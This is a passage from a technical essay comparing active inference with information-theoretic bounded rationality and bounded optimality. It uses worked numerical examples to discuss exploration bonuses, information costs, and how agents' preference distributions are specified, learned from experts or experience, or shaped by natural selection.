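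On three problems, the agent without the information term did worse than random actions. Its plans were too short to reach the goal, so it rated them all equally and stayed near its starting point. The cart-pole was different because random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent reached the goal by chance. In the mountain car problem, a random policy did almost as well as the full agent, so the 38 per cent there is weak evidence of skill.

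A Bayes-optimal agent would also explore in these problems, because what it learned in early episodes would help it collect reward in later ones. But it would have to consider everything it might learn over thousands of steps, which no practical planner can do. The information term gives an agent with short plans a reason to explore before it can predict how the knowledge will lead to reward. On the pendulum, the term also shrank as the agent learned. By the tenth episode it contributed about 0.03 nats per step, compared with a difference of about 7 nats in log-preference between the goal and the rest of the space.

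As with the rat, the scale of the agent's preferences determines how much exploration counts. One scale worked for all four problems, and scales as small as a tenth of it also worked on the three problems that Nuijten and de Vries tested further. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because information gains grow with the number of things the agent observes and preferences do not. Their planner also makes the same mistake the rat made at the cue. It counts the same information gain for every step the agent plans to spend in an unfamiliar place, although a second visit would teach the agent much less than the first.

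## What counts as a limit on rationality

No machine can work out the Bayes-optimal policy over thousands of steps, so real planners have to approximate it. Theorists often call such agents "bounded", but they disagree about whether the bound is an error in the agent's beliefs, a penalty for changing its choices, the capacity of its hardware, or the resources each step of its reasoning uses.

### Four meanings of "bounded"

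In active inference, the "bounded" in "bounded rationality" refers to variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Equivalently, its negative is a lower bound on the logarithm of the model evidence, the probability that the agent's model gives to its observations. In their 2013 paper, Friston and colleagues say that an agent that minimised surprise exactly would be perfectly rational, while one that minimises the bound is boundedly rational. They think living things can only minimise the bound.

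The usual approximation treats some unknowns as independent. Suppose the cook has two eggs from the same carton and knows that either both are fresh or both are rotten, with equal probability. A belief that treats the eggs as independent can't represent this. Among beliefs of that form, free energy is lowest when the cook is certain that both are fresh or certain that both are rotten. Either way, free energy exceeds surprise by ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This gap measures how wrong the belief is. It doesn't measure time or memory, and the cook could have worked out the exact answer in her head.

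Henriksen (2020), in *Variational Free Energy and Economics Optimizing With Biases and Bounded Rationality*, applies this definition to economics. He considers the objection that it describes only optimisation under constraints, and replies that his agent optimises its beliefs and doesn't explicitly maximise expected utility. But optimising beliefs can be as hard as maximising utility, so this difference alone doesn't make the agent's problem easier.

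Information-theoretic bounded rationality represents the limit as a penalty in the objective for moving away from a default. The commuter with the even default maximises her free energy functional exactly and still takes the bus 12 per cent of the time. By contrast, an agent that minimised variational free energy exactly would have no limit on its rationality, at least in its inferences.

Friston and colleagues regard their scheme as a special case of Ortega and Braun's, in which the utility is the log-probability that the agent's model gives to outcomes and their causes. In their 2020 comparison of the two kinds of free energy, Gottwald and Braun agree that either formula can be rewritten as the other, but they think the rewriting leaves out the reason for the limit. In bounded rationality, the inverse temperature comes from a constraint, such as a cap on how much information the agent can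 process. Variational free energy is a technique for finding a posterior without summing over every possibility, and it doesn't assume that any resource is limited.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a particular machine. A perfectly rational chess player would make the best move at every turn, but no program on an ordinary computer can do so in tournament time. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late. They therefore ask which program the machine should run:

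$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on $M$ in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. Russell and Subramanian call an agent that runs the best of these programs bounded-optimal. The machine can always meet this standard, because the definition covers only programs it can run.

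Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They look for the heuristic $h$, a procedure for making a decision, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big]$$

where $t_h$ is the time the heuristic takes, $\rho$ is the mental resources it ties up and $\lambda$ is what those resources would be worth if the person used them for something else. A heuristic can use only the elementary steps that a brain can perform. Lieder and Griffiths give counting and remembering as examples of such steps, and applying Bayes' theorem as an example of what isn't one. On this view, the approximate Bayesian inference in active inference would itself have to consist of simpler steps, each with its own cost.

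### Who works out the cost of thinking

If the value of a decision depends on the cost of thinking, the agent seems to need to work out that cost before it can decide. Ortega and colleagues explain that this leads to an infinite regress. Suppose the agent maximises $U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$ rather than $U(\pi)$ alone, where $U(\pi)$ is the utility of plan $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ is the cost of evaluating it. Finding the plan with the highest $U'$ is another perfectly rational decision problem. Evaluating $U'$ also has a cost, which the agent should subtract too, and so on without end.

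Russell and Subramanian add that the new problem is often harder than the original. An agent can find the best of ten options by evaluating all ten. To find the best way of searching, it might have to compare all 9,864,101 orders in which it could examine some, all or none of the options. The agent can still use rough rules about how long to think, and Russell and Subramanian point out that limits on how far ahead a chess program looks have worked well. But they reject the idea that a rational agent must find the best deliberation for each decision.

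Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress with an agent that just tries to maximise $U$ until its resources run out. They model the interruption as a game in which nature secretly picks a penalty. The agent works through the solutions for one penalty after another, from the lightest to the heaviest, and must act on the one it has reached when nature stops it. For the commuter with the even default, an early stop might leave the probability of taking the train at 0.73, and later ones at 0.88 or 0.98. An observer who saw only her choices would think she had weighed utility against the resources used in deliberating.

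But not every interrupted search looks like this. If the commuter considered her routes in alphabetical order and had to stop after the first, she would always take the bus. With an even default, no positive inverse temperature makes the bus more likely than the train. An observer could invent another penalty to explain her choice, but Ortega and colleagues note that one can construct an objective to fit any policy. The explanation is informative only if we fix the form of the penalty before looking at the choices. The answer also does not explain who picked a search method that improves her choices in the right order.

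In bounded optimality, the designer picks the method. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the program need not represent it. One of their examples is a machine that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures: one takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the best result it has finished.

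| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The designer can work out this table once and install the best program. The machine then sorts letters without calculating whether to spend more time computing.

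The designer may not know the deadlines in advance, as in the case of Ortega's agent, but faster hardware can make up for this. Russell and Subramanian construct a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the actual deadline arrives. The program needs a machine four times as fast, on which it has the fast result after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, "fast, then medium" takes 2 seconds to produce its first result and 7 to produce its second.

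This approach ends the regress for the agent by giving the hard problem to the designer, whose own limits don't appear in the definition. The designer's search can be enormous, since an 8-megabyte memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which of them plays the best chess. They also accept that a learning agent may have no stable best program, because it has to keep rewriting itself as its situation changes.

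People have no designer, so Lieder and Griffiths assign the designer's job to evolution, childhood development and learning. A shopper who only compares prices doesn't have to discover that rule on the spot. However, learning happens in the same limited mind, and a person with many heuristics still has to choose one. Lieder and Griffiths concede that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics and that these won't be perfectly resource-rational. The regress then ends at a rule that nobody has optimised, as it probably does for most agents.

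### A benefit in one theory and a cost in the other

Both active inference and information-theoretic bounded rationality include a KL divergence between an "after" and a "before", but with opposite signs. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* adds this term to the value of a plan:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid o, a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big)\Big]$$

In their 2019 paper, Gottwald and Braun subtract this one from the value of a choice:

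$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, D_{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)$$

In their two-page comment *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) accept that such terms can represent a bonus for exploring under certain conditions. They offer a complementary interpretation, in which the terms represent the cost of processing information.

The first formula compares beliefs about the world before and after an observation, and the second compares choice probabilities before and after deliberation. Both changes can happen on the same morning. Suppose, as before, that the train is the better option on 80 per cent of days and the commuter looks up which kind of day it is. Her belief that the train is better goes from 0.8 to either 1 or 0, an average information gain of 0.500 nats. She then adjusts her choice probabilities, and this change averages 0.135 nats if she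 starts from the best default.

If only 10 per cent of days were bus days, the best default would be to take the train every day, and the information cost would be zero. Looking up the day would still yield 0.325 nats, which expected free energy would count as a benefit even though nothing she learned would change her choice. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* notes that this benefit disappears when new observations stop changing the agent's beliefs, which is different from no longer changing its choices.

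The opposite signs therefore don't contradict each other, and an agent could value learning while incurring a penalty for changing its choices. Both quantities are in nats, but they don't cancel unless someone decides their relative weight.

Active inference also uses both signs for changes in belief. We can write the variational free energy of an observation as

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

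When the cook's egg floats, her belief moves 0.448 nats from her prior. The complexity term penalizes this divergence, which keeps her from changing her mind more than the evidence justifies. Before she decides whether to do the test, the same divergence averaged over both possible results is 0.113 nats. It counts as a benefit in expected free energy, because a larger expected change means she has more to learn from the test.

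### Whether either theory saves computation

Neither kind of KL term directly measures how many steps a machine performs. The KL term for the tenant's search grows only with the logarithm of the number of flats she examines, so it doubles from 6.9 nats for finding the one suitable flat in 1,000 to 13.8 nats for finding one in a million. A computer that checks 1,000 flats a second needs about one second for the first search and 17 minutes for the second.

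Gottwald and Braun (2018) argue that the KL divergence can stand in for any resource, because using more of a resource always goes with processing more information. This works if the resource has a fixed cap. For example, a tenant who takes the first flat above some cut-off can view ten flats on average under a cap of ln 10 nats, and capping the average at ten viewings would have the same effect.

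The information cost doesn't work if she has to decide how much searching is worthwhile. Suppose the flats range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and each viewing lowers her utility by 0.005. She does best to accept only the top tenth, which takes ten viewings on average. An information cost with $\alpha = 20$ gives the same cut-off. Now suppose she will stay ten times as long, so quality matters ten times as much. If each viewing still lowers her utility by 0.005, she should hold out for the top 3.2 per cent, which takes about 32 viewings. With the information cost, she would hold out for the top 1 per cent, which takes 100. The 68 extra viewings lower her utility by 0.34, and the better flat adds only 0.11.

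In the 2020 comparison, Gottwald and Braun accept a related limit. A penalty that depends only on the default and final choice probabilities doesn't reflect how the agent got from one to the other. It can stand in for a single resource, such as time, but it can't determine how an agent should balance time against memory or energy. They treat the theory as a baseline for judging real procedures and say it doesn't supply one.

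Ortega and colleagues' sampler is such a procedure, and it can save work when good options are common. With a suitable aspiration level, an agent can tell whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, whereas identifying the best option requires comparing it with all the others. The agent can also shorten the wait by dividing the sampling among several processors, although the total number of options it examines stays about the same.

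Standard active inference has a different problem because each plan has its own expected free energy, as *Deep temporal models and active inference* describes. If an agent has four actions and looks ten steps ahead, it has 4¹⁰, or about a million, plans to score. At a million plans a second, this takes about one second, but looking 20 steps ahead would take almost 13 days. Simulations avoid this by keeping the number of plans small, as with the ten pairs of moves in the T-maze.

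Most of this work is unnecessary for the underpowered car in the valley. With five engine settings and 16 steps, there are about 150 billion sequences to score. But because the agent can see its position and velocity, an ordinary planner can work backwards from the last step. With 1,024 states, it evaluates only 1,024 × 5 × 16 = 81,920 combinations of state, setting and step. Sophisticated inference also works backwards, but when states are hidden, the number of possible futures still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

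An active inference agent saves computation by approximating its beliefs. An exact belief about 20 yes/no facts may need a probability for each of 1,048,576 combinations, while a belief that treats the facts as independent needs only 20 probabilities. An agent with an ordinary utility function can use the same shortcut, so the saving doesn't depend on expressing goals as prior preferences.

The shortcut can also keep an agent from pursuing its goal. Gottwald and Braun found in 2020 that agents that treated their successive positions as independent could fail to head for a goal even in a simple grid world. The Bethe approximation is better. It keeps neighbouring steps linked, and it is exact for the chain-like models common in active inference. An agent that uses it on these models has no inference error, so it would count as perfectly rational in Friston's sense even if it ran out of time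 while scoring its plans.

Gottwald and Braun raise a further difficulty for defining bounded rationality as approximate inference. Normally, an agent doing approximate inference adjusts its beliefs to fit a fixed target. In standard active inference, the target includes expected free energy, which depends on those beliefs, so the target changes as the agent adjusts them. The usual algorithm ignores this dependence when it updates beliefs about states, so perception and action in effect minimise two different free energies. In their grid worlds, accounting for the dependence could change the agent's behaviour considerably. An agent's shortfall from perfect rationality is hard to define as an approximation error when there is no single exact answer to approximate.

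### What a preference distribution gives a limited agent

A preference distribution specifies which outcomes an agent should aim for and how strongly to prefer one to another, but not which plan to examine first, how many to examine or when to stop. The cook's odds of nine to one for an intact omelette are the same whether she has ten seconds or an hour to decide.

Gottwald and Braun suggest that a broad preference distribution could describe a satisficer, an agent content with a wide range of outcomes. Such an agent could save effort by stopping at the first plan likely to lead to one of those outcomes, but it would need a separate stopping rule, because a standard active inference agent scores every plan however broad its preferences are.

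A default distribution is more useful than a preference distribution for guiding a search, because it covers actions. The commuter can draw "train" from her default, check whether the train is good enough, and take it. A preference distribution usually covers outcomes, so an agent that draws an outcome from it still has to work out how to bring that outcome about.

Gottwald and Braun consider an agent that draws a goal from its preferences and then plans for that goal alone. The agent avoids comparing every outcome, but it ignores how likely it is to achieve each one. Suppose a diner prefers a famous restaurant to a café by nine to one. The restaurant has a free table one evening in 100, and the café always has one. If she draws her goal from her preferences, she sets out for the restaurant nine evenings in ten, and on almost all of those evenings she goes hungry. If she weights each preference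 by her chance of getting a table, the café scores 0.1 against the restaurant's 0.009, and she chooses the café 92 per cent of the time. But she then has to estimate her chances at both places before she picks a goal, which is part of the planning she was trying to avoid.

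## How a preference distribution is chosen or learned

In most simulations, a designer specifies the agent's preferences, such as the diner's nine-to-one odds for the famous restaurant, after deciding what the preferences are about, how sharp to make them and whether they change over time. A few researchers instead let the agent learn its preferences from an expert's behaviour or its own experience. Some theorists attribute the preferences of living things to natural selection.

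### Preferring a state or preferring a reading

Suppose a homeowner's boiler is either sound or faulty. She can't see inside it, but it has a light that shows green 80 per cent of the time when the boiler is sound and red 80 per cent of the time when it's faulty. The boiler's condition is a hidden state and the light's colour is an outcome, and she could have preferences over either. If she only wants to see green, she can get that by fitting a green bulb instead of repairing the boiler.

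This is a reason to define preferences over states, but doing so isn't always practical. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, analyse how the two kinds of preference fit together, and add in a later revision that a designer can't specify preferred states without a model of them. When a neural network learns the model, its internal states may have no clear meaning, so the designer may not know which of them stands for a sound boiler, whereas readings are available from the start.

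The main result concerns agents that need both. Active inference researchers use four versions of expected free energy, and Champion and colleagues tried to derive them all from one root definition. If the root is risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, the derivation works, but it assumes that the goal contains the same outcome map as the forecast. A homeowner who wants a sound boiler must then want whatever colours a sound boiler produces, so her preferences over states determine her preferences over outcomes:

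$$\tilde{P}(o) = \sum_s P(o \mid s)\,\tilde{P}(s)$$

If the light is right 80 per cent of the time and the designer gives a sound boiler a preference of $p$, her preference for a green light is 0.8$p$ + 0.2(1 − $p$), or 0.2 + 0.6$p$, which must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A preference of 0.9 for green would require a preference of 1.17 for a sound boiler and −0.17 for a faulty one, neither of which is a probability. A light that was right 99 per cent of the time would allow anything from 0.01 to 0.99, while one that was right half the time would allow only 0.5. The designer can choose any preference over outcomes only when each state always produces its own distinct outcome.

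In practice, a poor sensor doesn't limit what an agent can want. The 2024 version says that the agent can't have arbitrary preferences over observations. The revision applies this restriction only to cases that require preferences over both states and observations, and acknowledges that working programs are unaffected. An agent with a preference of 0.9 for green and no preferences over states can still score its plans. However, results proved for the state version of the score may not apply to this agent.

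Theorists who start from states instead can justify risk over states plus ambiguity by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but they can derive only two of the four versions from that formulation. They can derive all four from the outcome version, but Champion and colleagues find no such justification for it.

They leave open whether the choice affects behaviour, but in the boiler example it could. If the homeowner's preference for a sound boiler is 0.9, her preference for a green light is 0.74. A boiler that is certainly faulty has 2.197 nats more risk than one that is certainly sound when risk is measured over states, but only 0.628 nats more when it is measured over colours, because the unreliable light makes the two conditions look more alike. Ambiguity is the same in both versions, so the goal has less than a third as much weight relative to ambiguity when she expresses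 it over colours. This makes her more willing to accept a faulty boiler in exchange for a clearer signal.

### Sharp, soft and intermediate goals

Torresan and colleagues tested two other choices. The first is whether the preference distribution is sharp (or "hard"), with nearly all its probability on one state, or soft, with its probability spread over several. The second is whether the designer uses the same distribution at every time step or supplies a series of intermediate goals, which they call goal shaping. They compare these choices to ones in reinforcement learning, where a designer can give rewards rarely or often, and can add rewards for progress.

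The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which tile they were on, and every move worked, but they had to learn what the moves did. They had no record of their own actions, so they had to infer them from the tiles they had visited. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves in any of four directions, so there were 256 possible plans. Six succeeded, each with two moves down and two to the right. The soft preferences became weaker with distance from the goal. Ten agents of each of four kinds played 200 episodes.

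| Preferences | Intermediate goals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Yes | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth |
| Soft | Yes | Often all ten, but fewer in several episodes even after the seventeenth |
| Soft | No | About 75% of episodes |
| Sharp | No | About 71% of episodes |

The last two figures are converted from those in the paper. It reports that these agents reached the goal 15 and 14.2 per cent of the time, but these percentages seem to count time steps, because the paper refers to maps of how often the agents occupied each tile. An agent that needs four moves can be on the goal tile only at the last of the five steps, so it can score at most 20 per cent. Dividing by 20 per cent gives 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. This fits the paper's success curves, in which at least six of the ten agents reached the goal in most episodes after a sharp drop around episode 50.

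The agents with sharp intermediate goals performed best but learned least about their world. They settled on one of the six routes, while the agents without intermediate goals found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this.

Agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the risk term, which measures how far a plan's predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred ones. An agent that has rarely tried a plan can predict its outcome only vaguely, and a vague prediction can diverge less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile.

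A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. A sharp preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01, while a soft preference divides a tile's probability by about 2.7 for each extra move from the goal. The agent knows exactly where a familiar, successful route leads, but for an untried plan it considers all nine tiles equally likely at every step. The table gives the total risk in nats, where lower is better.

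| Preference distribution | Familiar successful route | Untried plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, final goal at every step | 13.90 | 7.62 |
| Soft, final goal at every step | 9.26 | 2.47 |
| Sharp, final goal at the last step only | 0.08 | 1.91 |
| Sharp, intermediate goals | 0.33 | 7.62 |

In the first row, the successful route scores badly because the agent predicts that it will spend three steps away from the goal, and each step is penalised. The untried plan avoids much of that penalty only because the agent is uncertain where it leads. Setting intermediate goals solves the problem. Applying the goal only to the last step, as in the 2012 simulation of the car in the valley, also solves it and doesn't require the designer to know the route.

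Torresan and colleagues recommend softer preferences as a way to limit the error. The calculation doesn't support this, since the untried plan is favored by a slightly larger margin in the second row than in the first. But the calculation exaggerates how little an agent knows about an untried plan and includes only the risk term. Their experiment supports the recommendation only weakly, because two groups of ten agents differed by about four percentage points.

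With intermediate goals, soft preferences were worse than sharp ones. Each move had only one possible result, so no forecast could match a spread-out preference at each step, and the risk of every plan ended up between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between good and bad plans. The agents still usually succeeded because they picked the move with the highest total probability across plans instead of following the single most probable plan.

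A test this small can't establish which kind of preference is best in general. The grid had no obstacles or chance events, and the agents had no time for a wrong move. The designers of the intermediate goals already knew a complete route, so it isn't surprising that agents with those goals followed it. The fault in the risk term is the more useful finding, because it could affect any agent that applies a distant goal to every step of a plan it hasn't learned to predict.

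### Preferences copied from an expert

An expert may know the route when the designer doesn't. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, use the underpowered car problem to explain why knowing the route matters. A preference for being near the parking place, applied at every step, penalises the car for backing away to gain momentum. They call this a global preference and propose replacing it with a local one that depends on the agent's current situation.

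One study trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from an expert. Given what the agent sees now, the network estimates what the expert would see next, and the agent uses that estimate as its preference distribution. At the bottom of the valley, for example, the agent may prefer to be a little further up the slope that leads away from the goal. The agent then learns to act by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the log-preference plus an information term as its reward.

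Shin and colleagues averaged their results over 50 runs. In the valley, the agent with a global preference learned little, while the agent with the expert's preferences learned to park. On a second problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the global preference worked, but the agent learned more slowly. It probably worked because the cart stays near its starting point, so its immediate and final goals are much the same. On the third problem, swinging up a two-jointed arm, they didn't test a global preference because it was unclear how to define one. The information term made little difference to performance on any of the three problems.

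Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Shin and colleagues' new method did better than an established version of it in a comparison on two problems. But copying the expert's actions worked about as well as the new method on the valley problem and better on the pole problem. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple problems and that learning was unstable.

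The experts were agents from a public library of trained reinforcement learning systems, so their behaviour already reflected a reward that somebody had designed. The method passes on the effects of that reward but doesn't explain where goals come from.

A preference distribution learned from an expert also treats the expert's means as ends. If the car were given an engine strong enough to drive straight up the hill, an agent whose only preference is to be parked there could change its plan. An agent with the expert's local preferences would still prefer to back up the other slope first. It would also copy the expert's mistakes and habits, because the network learns what usually comes next but not why.

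### Preferences counted from experience

An agent can also learn preferences without an expert. *Active Inference*, the 2019 comparison with reinforcement learning, notes that without reward, agents can still learn priors over their observations and form habits of seeking clear information. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues built this into a method called Pepper in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021).

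The agent first learns a model of its world, which the researchers then freeze. It starts the next phase with a count of 1 for every outcome, so it has no preferences. After each episode it adds to the count of each outcome it met, in proportion to how often it met it. Its average preference for an outcome is that outcome's share of the total:

$$\tilde{P}(o_i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is the count for outcome $i$. Suppose there are four kinds of tile and the agent takes 96 steps, all on neutral tiles, adding 1 to the neutral count each time. Its preference for neutral tiles rises from 0.25 to 0.97, while its preference for the goal tile falls to 0.01. These preferences then guide its choices in the next episode.

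Sajid and colleagues tested preference learning over 50 episodes on a frozen lake, a 16-by-16 grid of tiles with all rewards removed. Agents that learned preferences over tile types mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, which covered much of the map, though some preferred a sub-goal tile. Agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small area when the map stayed the same, and became steadily more confident in their preference for it. They explored most widely when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they again stopped exploring and headed straight for one of two preferred places, whatever the map looked like.

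In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls. An agent that started next to a wall often stayed there. Sajid and colleagues say this happened because the counts for grey built up quickly, there were few possible situations, and the agent could predict what it would see.

An agent that learns its preference distribution from where it has been can come to prefer a dark room. The usual reply to the dark-room objection, that a creature leaves because its preference distribution makes darkness improbable, fails for such an agent. Suppose it starts with counts of 99 for light and 1 for darkness, so its preference for darkness is 0.01. After 900 steps in the dark, each adding 1 to the darkness count, that preference is 0.90. The risk of staying has fallen from 4.6 nats to 0.1, although the room has not improved.

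Critics can therefore say that preferences learned this way endorse whatever usually happens. The agent's own choices partly determine what happens, but it starts with no preferences, so its early choices reflect its curiosity and the layout of the map. Early luck also shapes the learned preferences. Suppose a diner starts with a count of 1 for each of two equally good cafés, picks between them in proportion to the counts, and adds 1 to a café's count each time she visits it. Over many visits, her preference for the first café will settle at some value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so another diner with identical tastes could end up with the opposite preference.

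Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that learned preferences can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. They also warn that a designer who uses the method gives up the only clear way of telling the agent what to do, so the method is unsuitable for driverless cars unless someone establishes precise preferences under supervision.

The method may be more convincing as a model of habit. Practice changes these preferences even when the outcomes don't improve for the agent, which is how the commuter's bus habit formed. People do grow attached to familiar places and routines, sometimes against their interests.

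Counting also has a technical advantage, at least in the boiler example, because the learned preferences would obey Champion and colleagues' constraint in the long run. The light will be green between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, however often the boiler is sound, so the learned preference will approach an allowed one. Champion and colleagues raise the question of whether learned preferences obey the constraint but don't pursue it. A preference learned from a short run can still break the constraint. If the homeowner starts with a count of 1 for each colour and sees green eight times in a row, her preference for green is 0.9.

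### Preferences set by natural selection

The evolutionary account draws on a longer history than one agent's life. Friston and colleagues (2012) describe learning at several speeds, with each slower process setting the priors for the faster ones. An animal infers what is happening now through brain activity, stores what it has learned by changing the strength of connections between neurons, and alters the form of its model by losing connections. Over generations, natural selection may act as Bayesian model selection, which favours the models that make the evidence most probable. They think this explains where priors come from.

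If animals inherit their preferences, natural selection changes the share of each type in the same way that Bayes' rule updates probabilities. Each type's share of the next generation is its present share times its number of offspring relative to the population average, which takes the place of the likelihood. Suppose half of a population prefers warm shelters and leaves 1.2 offspring for every one left by the indifferent half. Animals that prefer warm shelters then make up 55 per cent of the next generation and 97 per cent after 20 generations.

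But producing offspring is not the same as maximising model evidence. Suppose one animal is fed nine days in ten, another goes hungry nine days in ten, and each expects exactly that. Both have an average surprise of 0.325 nats a day, so their models fit their lives equally well, but only the first is likely to have many descendants. Friston and colleagues say that all these processes maximise model evidence, but evidence is the same for both animals, so it can't explain why selection would favour the well-fed one. Reproduction can explain this, and it makes some outcomes better for a lineage than others, however well the animal predicts them.

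An agent that learns its preferences by counting its experiences also counts the harmful ones. Natural selection avoids much of this problem because it tends to remove lineages that spend too long in harmful conditions. An animal can therefore inherit a preference for food even if it has rarely had enough to eat.

Selection is slow, however, and can only respond to what affected survival and reproduction in the past. It might explain why people want warmth and food, but it can't explain why someone prefers one café to another. The two accounts could work together, with agents inheriting preferences for a few vital conditions and learning the rest.

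In a scheme like Pepper, a designer could imitate this by giving some outcomes large starting counts, but that would only delay the change in preferences, as a stronger prior did for the hungry agent. If the agent in the dark room started with counts of 9,900 for light and 100 for darkness, 900 steps in the dark would raise its preference for darkness only from 0.01 to 0.09, but 90,000 steps would raise it to 0.90.

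## What human choices can and cannot show

Wherever a person's preferences come from, an observer usually has to infer them from what she does, and different combinations of goals, beliefs and habits can produce the same choices. The commuter with the bus habit values the train at 1 and the bus at 0, but takes the train only 45.1 per cent of the time. For two options, we can write the Gibbs formula as

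$$\ln\frac{P(\text{train})}{P(\text{bus})} = \ln\frac{Q(\text{train})}{Q(\text{bus})} + \alpha\,[U(\text{train}) - U(\text{bus})]$$

The left side is −0.197. With her actual default, the right side is −2.197 + 2 × 1. An observer who knows that α is 2 but assumes an even default sets the first term on the right to zero and concludes that the bus has the higher utility, by about 0.1. This observer gets her preference backwards but still predicts her choices perfectly, so watching her on more mornings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

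The same problem affects attempts to tell the theories apart. In *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025), the active inference agent's choice probabilities are its default probabilities multiplied by $e^{-\gamma G(a)}$ and rescaled, where $G(a)$ is expected free energy. If each action has one certain and visible outcome, $G(a)$ is −ln P̃(o), and the formula is the same as the bounded-rational agent's, with log-preference in place of utility. Choices between such actions therefore fit both theories equally well.

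### The complete class theorem

Active inference researchers often cite the complete class theorem to support their approach, as Friston and colleagues did when they moved costs into the prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) traces the theorem's simple form to the statisticians Erich Lehmann (1947) and Abraham Wald (1950). Every admissible rule is optimal for some prior belief, given fixed utilities and suitable conditions.

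Suppose the cook cracks her egg into the bowl if it sinks in water and leaves it out if it floats. If a small omelette is worth 0.8 to her, this rule is best for any prior probability between 0.47 and 0.97 that the egg is fresh. If a small omelette is worth only 0.5, the range is 0.18 to 0.89. The rule alone therefore doesn't tell us which of these values she places on a small omelette.

The theorem excludes some behaviour. If the small omelette is worth 0.8, a cook who cracked only the eggs that float would average 0.82 on fresh eggs and 0.16 on rotten ones. If she ignored the test and cracked one egg in ten at random, she would average 0.82 and 0.72, so no prior belief could justify cracking only the eggs that float. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) therefore overstates the result when it says that the theorem supplies suitable priors for "any pair of behaviours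 and preferences". *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* keeps the restriction to admissible rules, and uses the theorem to argue that every network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference.

If every admissible decision rule is optimal for some prior, finding such a prior for a person or a network is weak evidence that either holds that belief. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* accepts part of this. It says that whether the description fits a system's internal workings "cannot be answered" from outside, and mentions brain imaging and invasive recording as ways of looking inside.

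### Trading probability for desirability

Savage derived unique beliefs from choices, but his agent has to rank every conceivable act, including ones she considers impossible. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped that requirement. In his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, people have both beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow". The desirability of a proposition $A$ is an average over the ways $A_i$ in which it could be true:

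$$Des(A) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\,Des(A_i)$$

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does, she might drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. Every proposition in the theory divides into further possibilities in this way, and none has a desirability independent of belief.

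The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit this formula, and restated the result in Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. The preferences don't generally determine a single probability function. To see why, set the zero of desirability at the average over everything that might happen, choose a number $c$, and replace both functions:

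$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[1 + c\,Des(A)], \qquad Des'(A) = \frac{Des(A)}{1 + c\,Des(A)}$$

The product of probability and desirability stays the same for every proposition. The order of the desirabilities also stays the same, as long as every term in brackets is positive. The table shows an example with $c = 1$.

| | Probability of rain | Desirability of rain | Probability of sun | Desirability of sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
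| First description | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second description | 0.36 | −0.67 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

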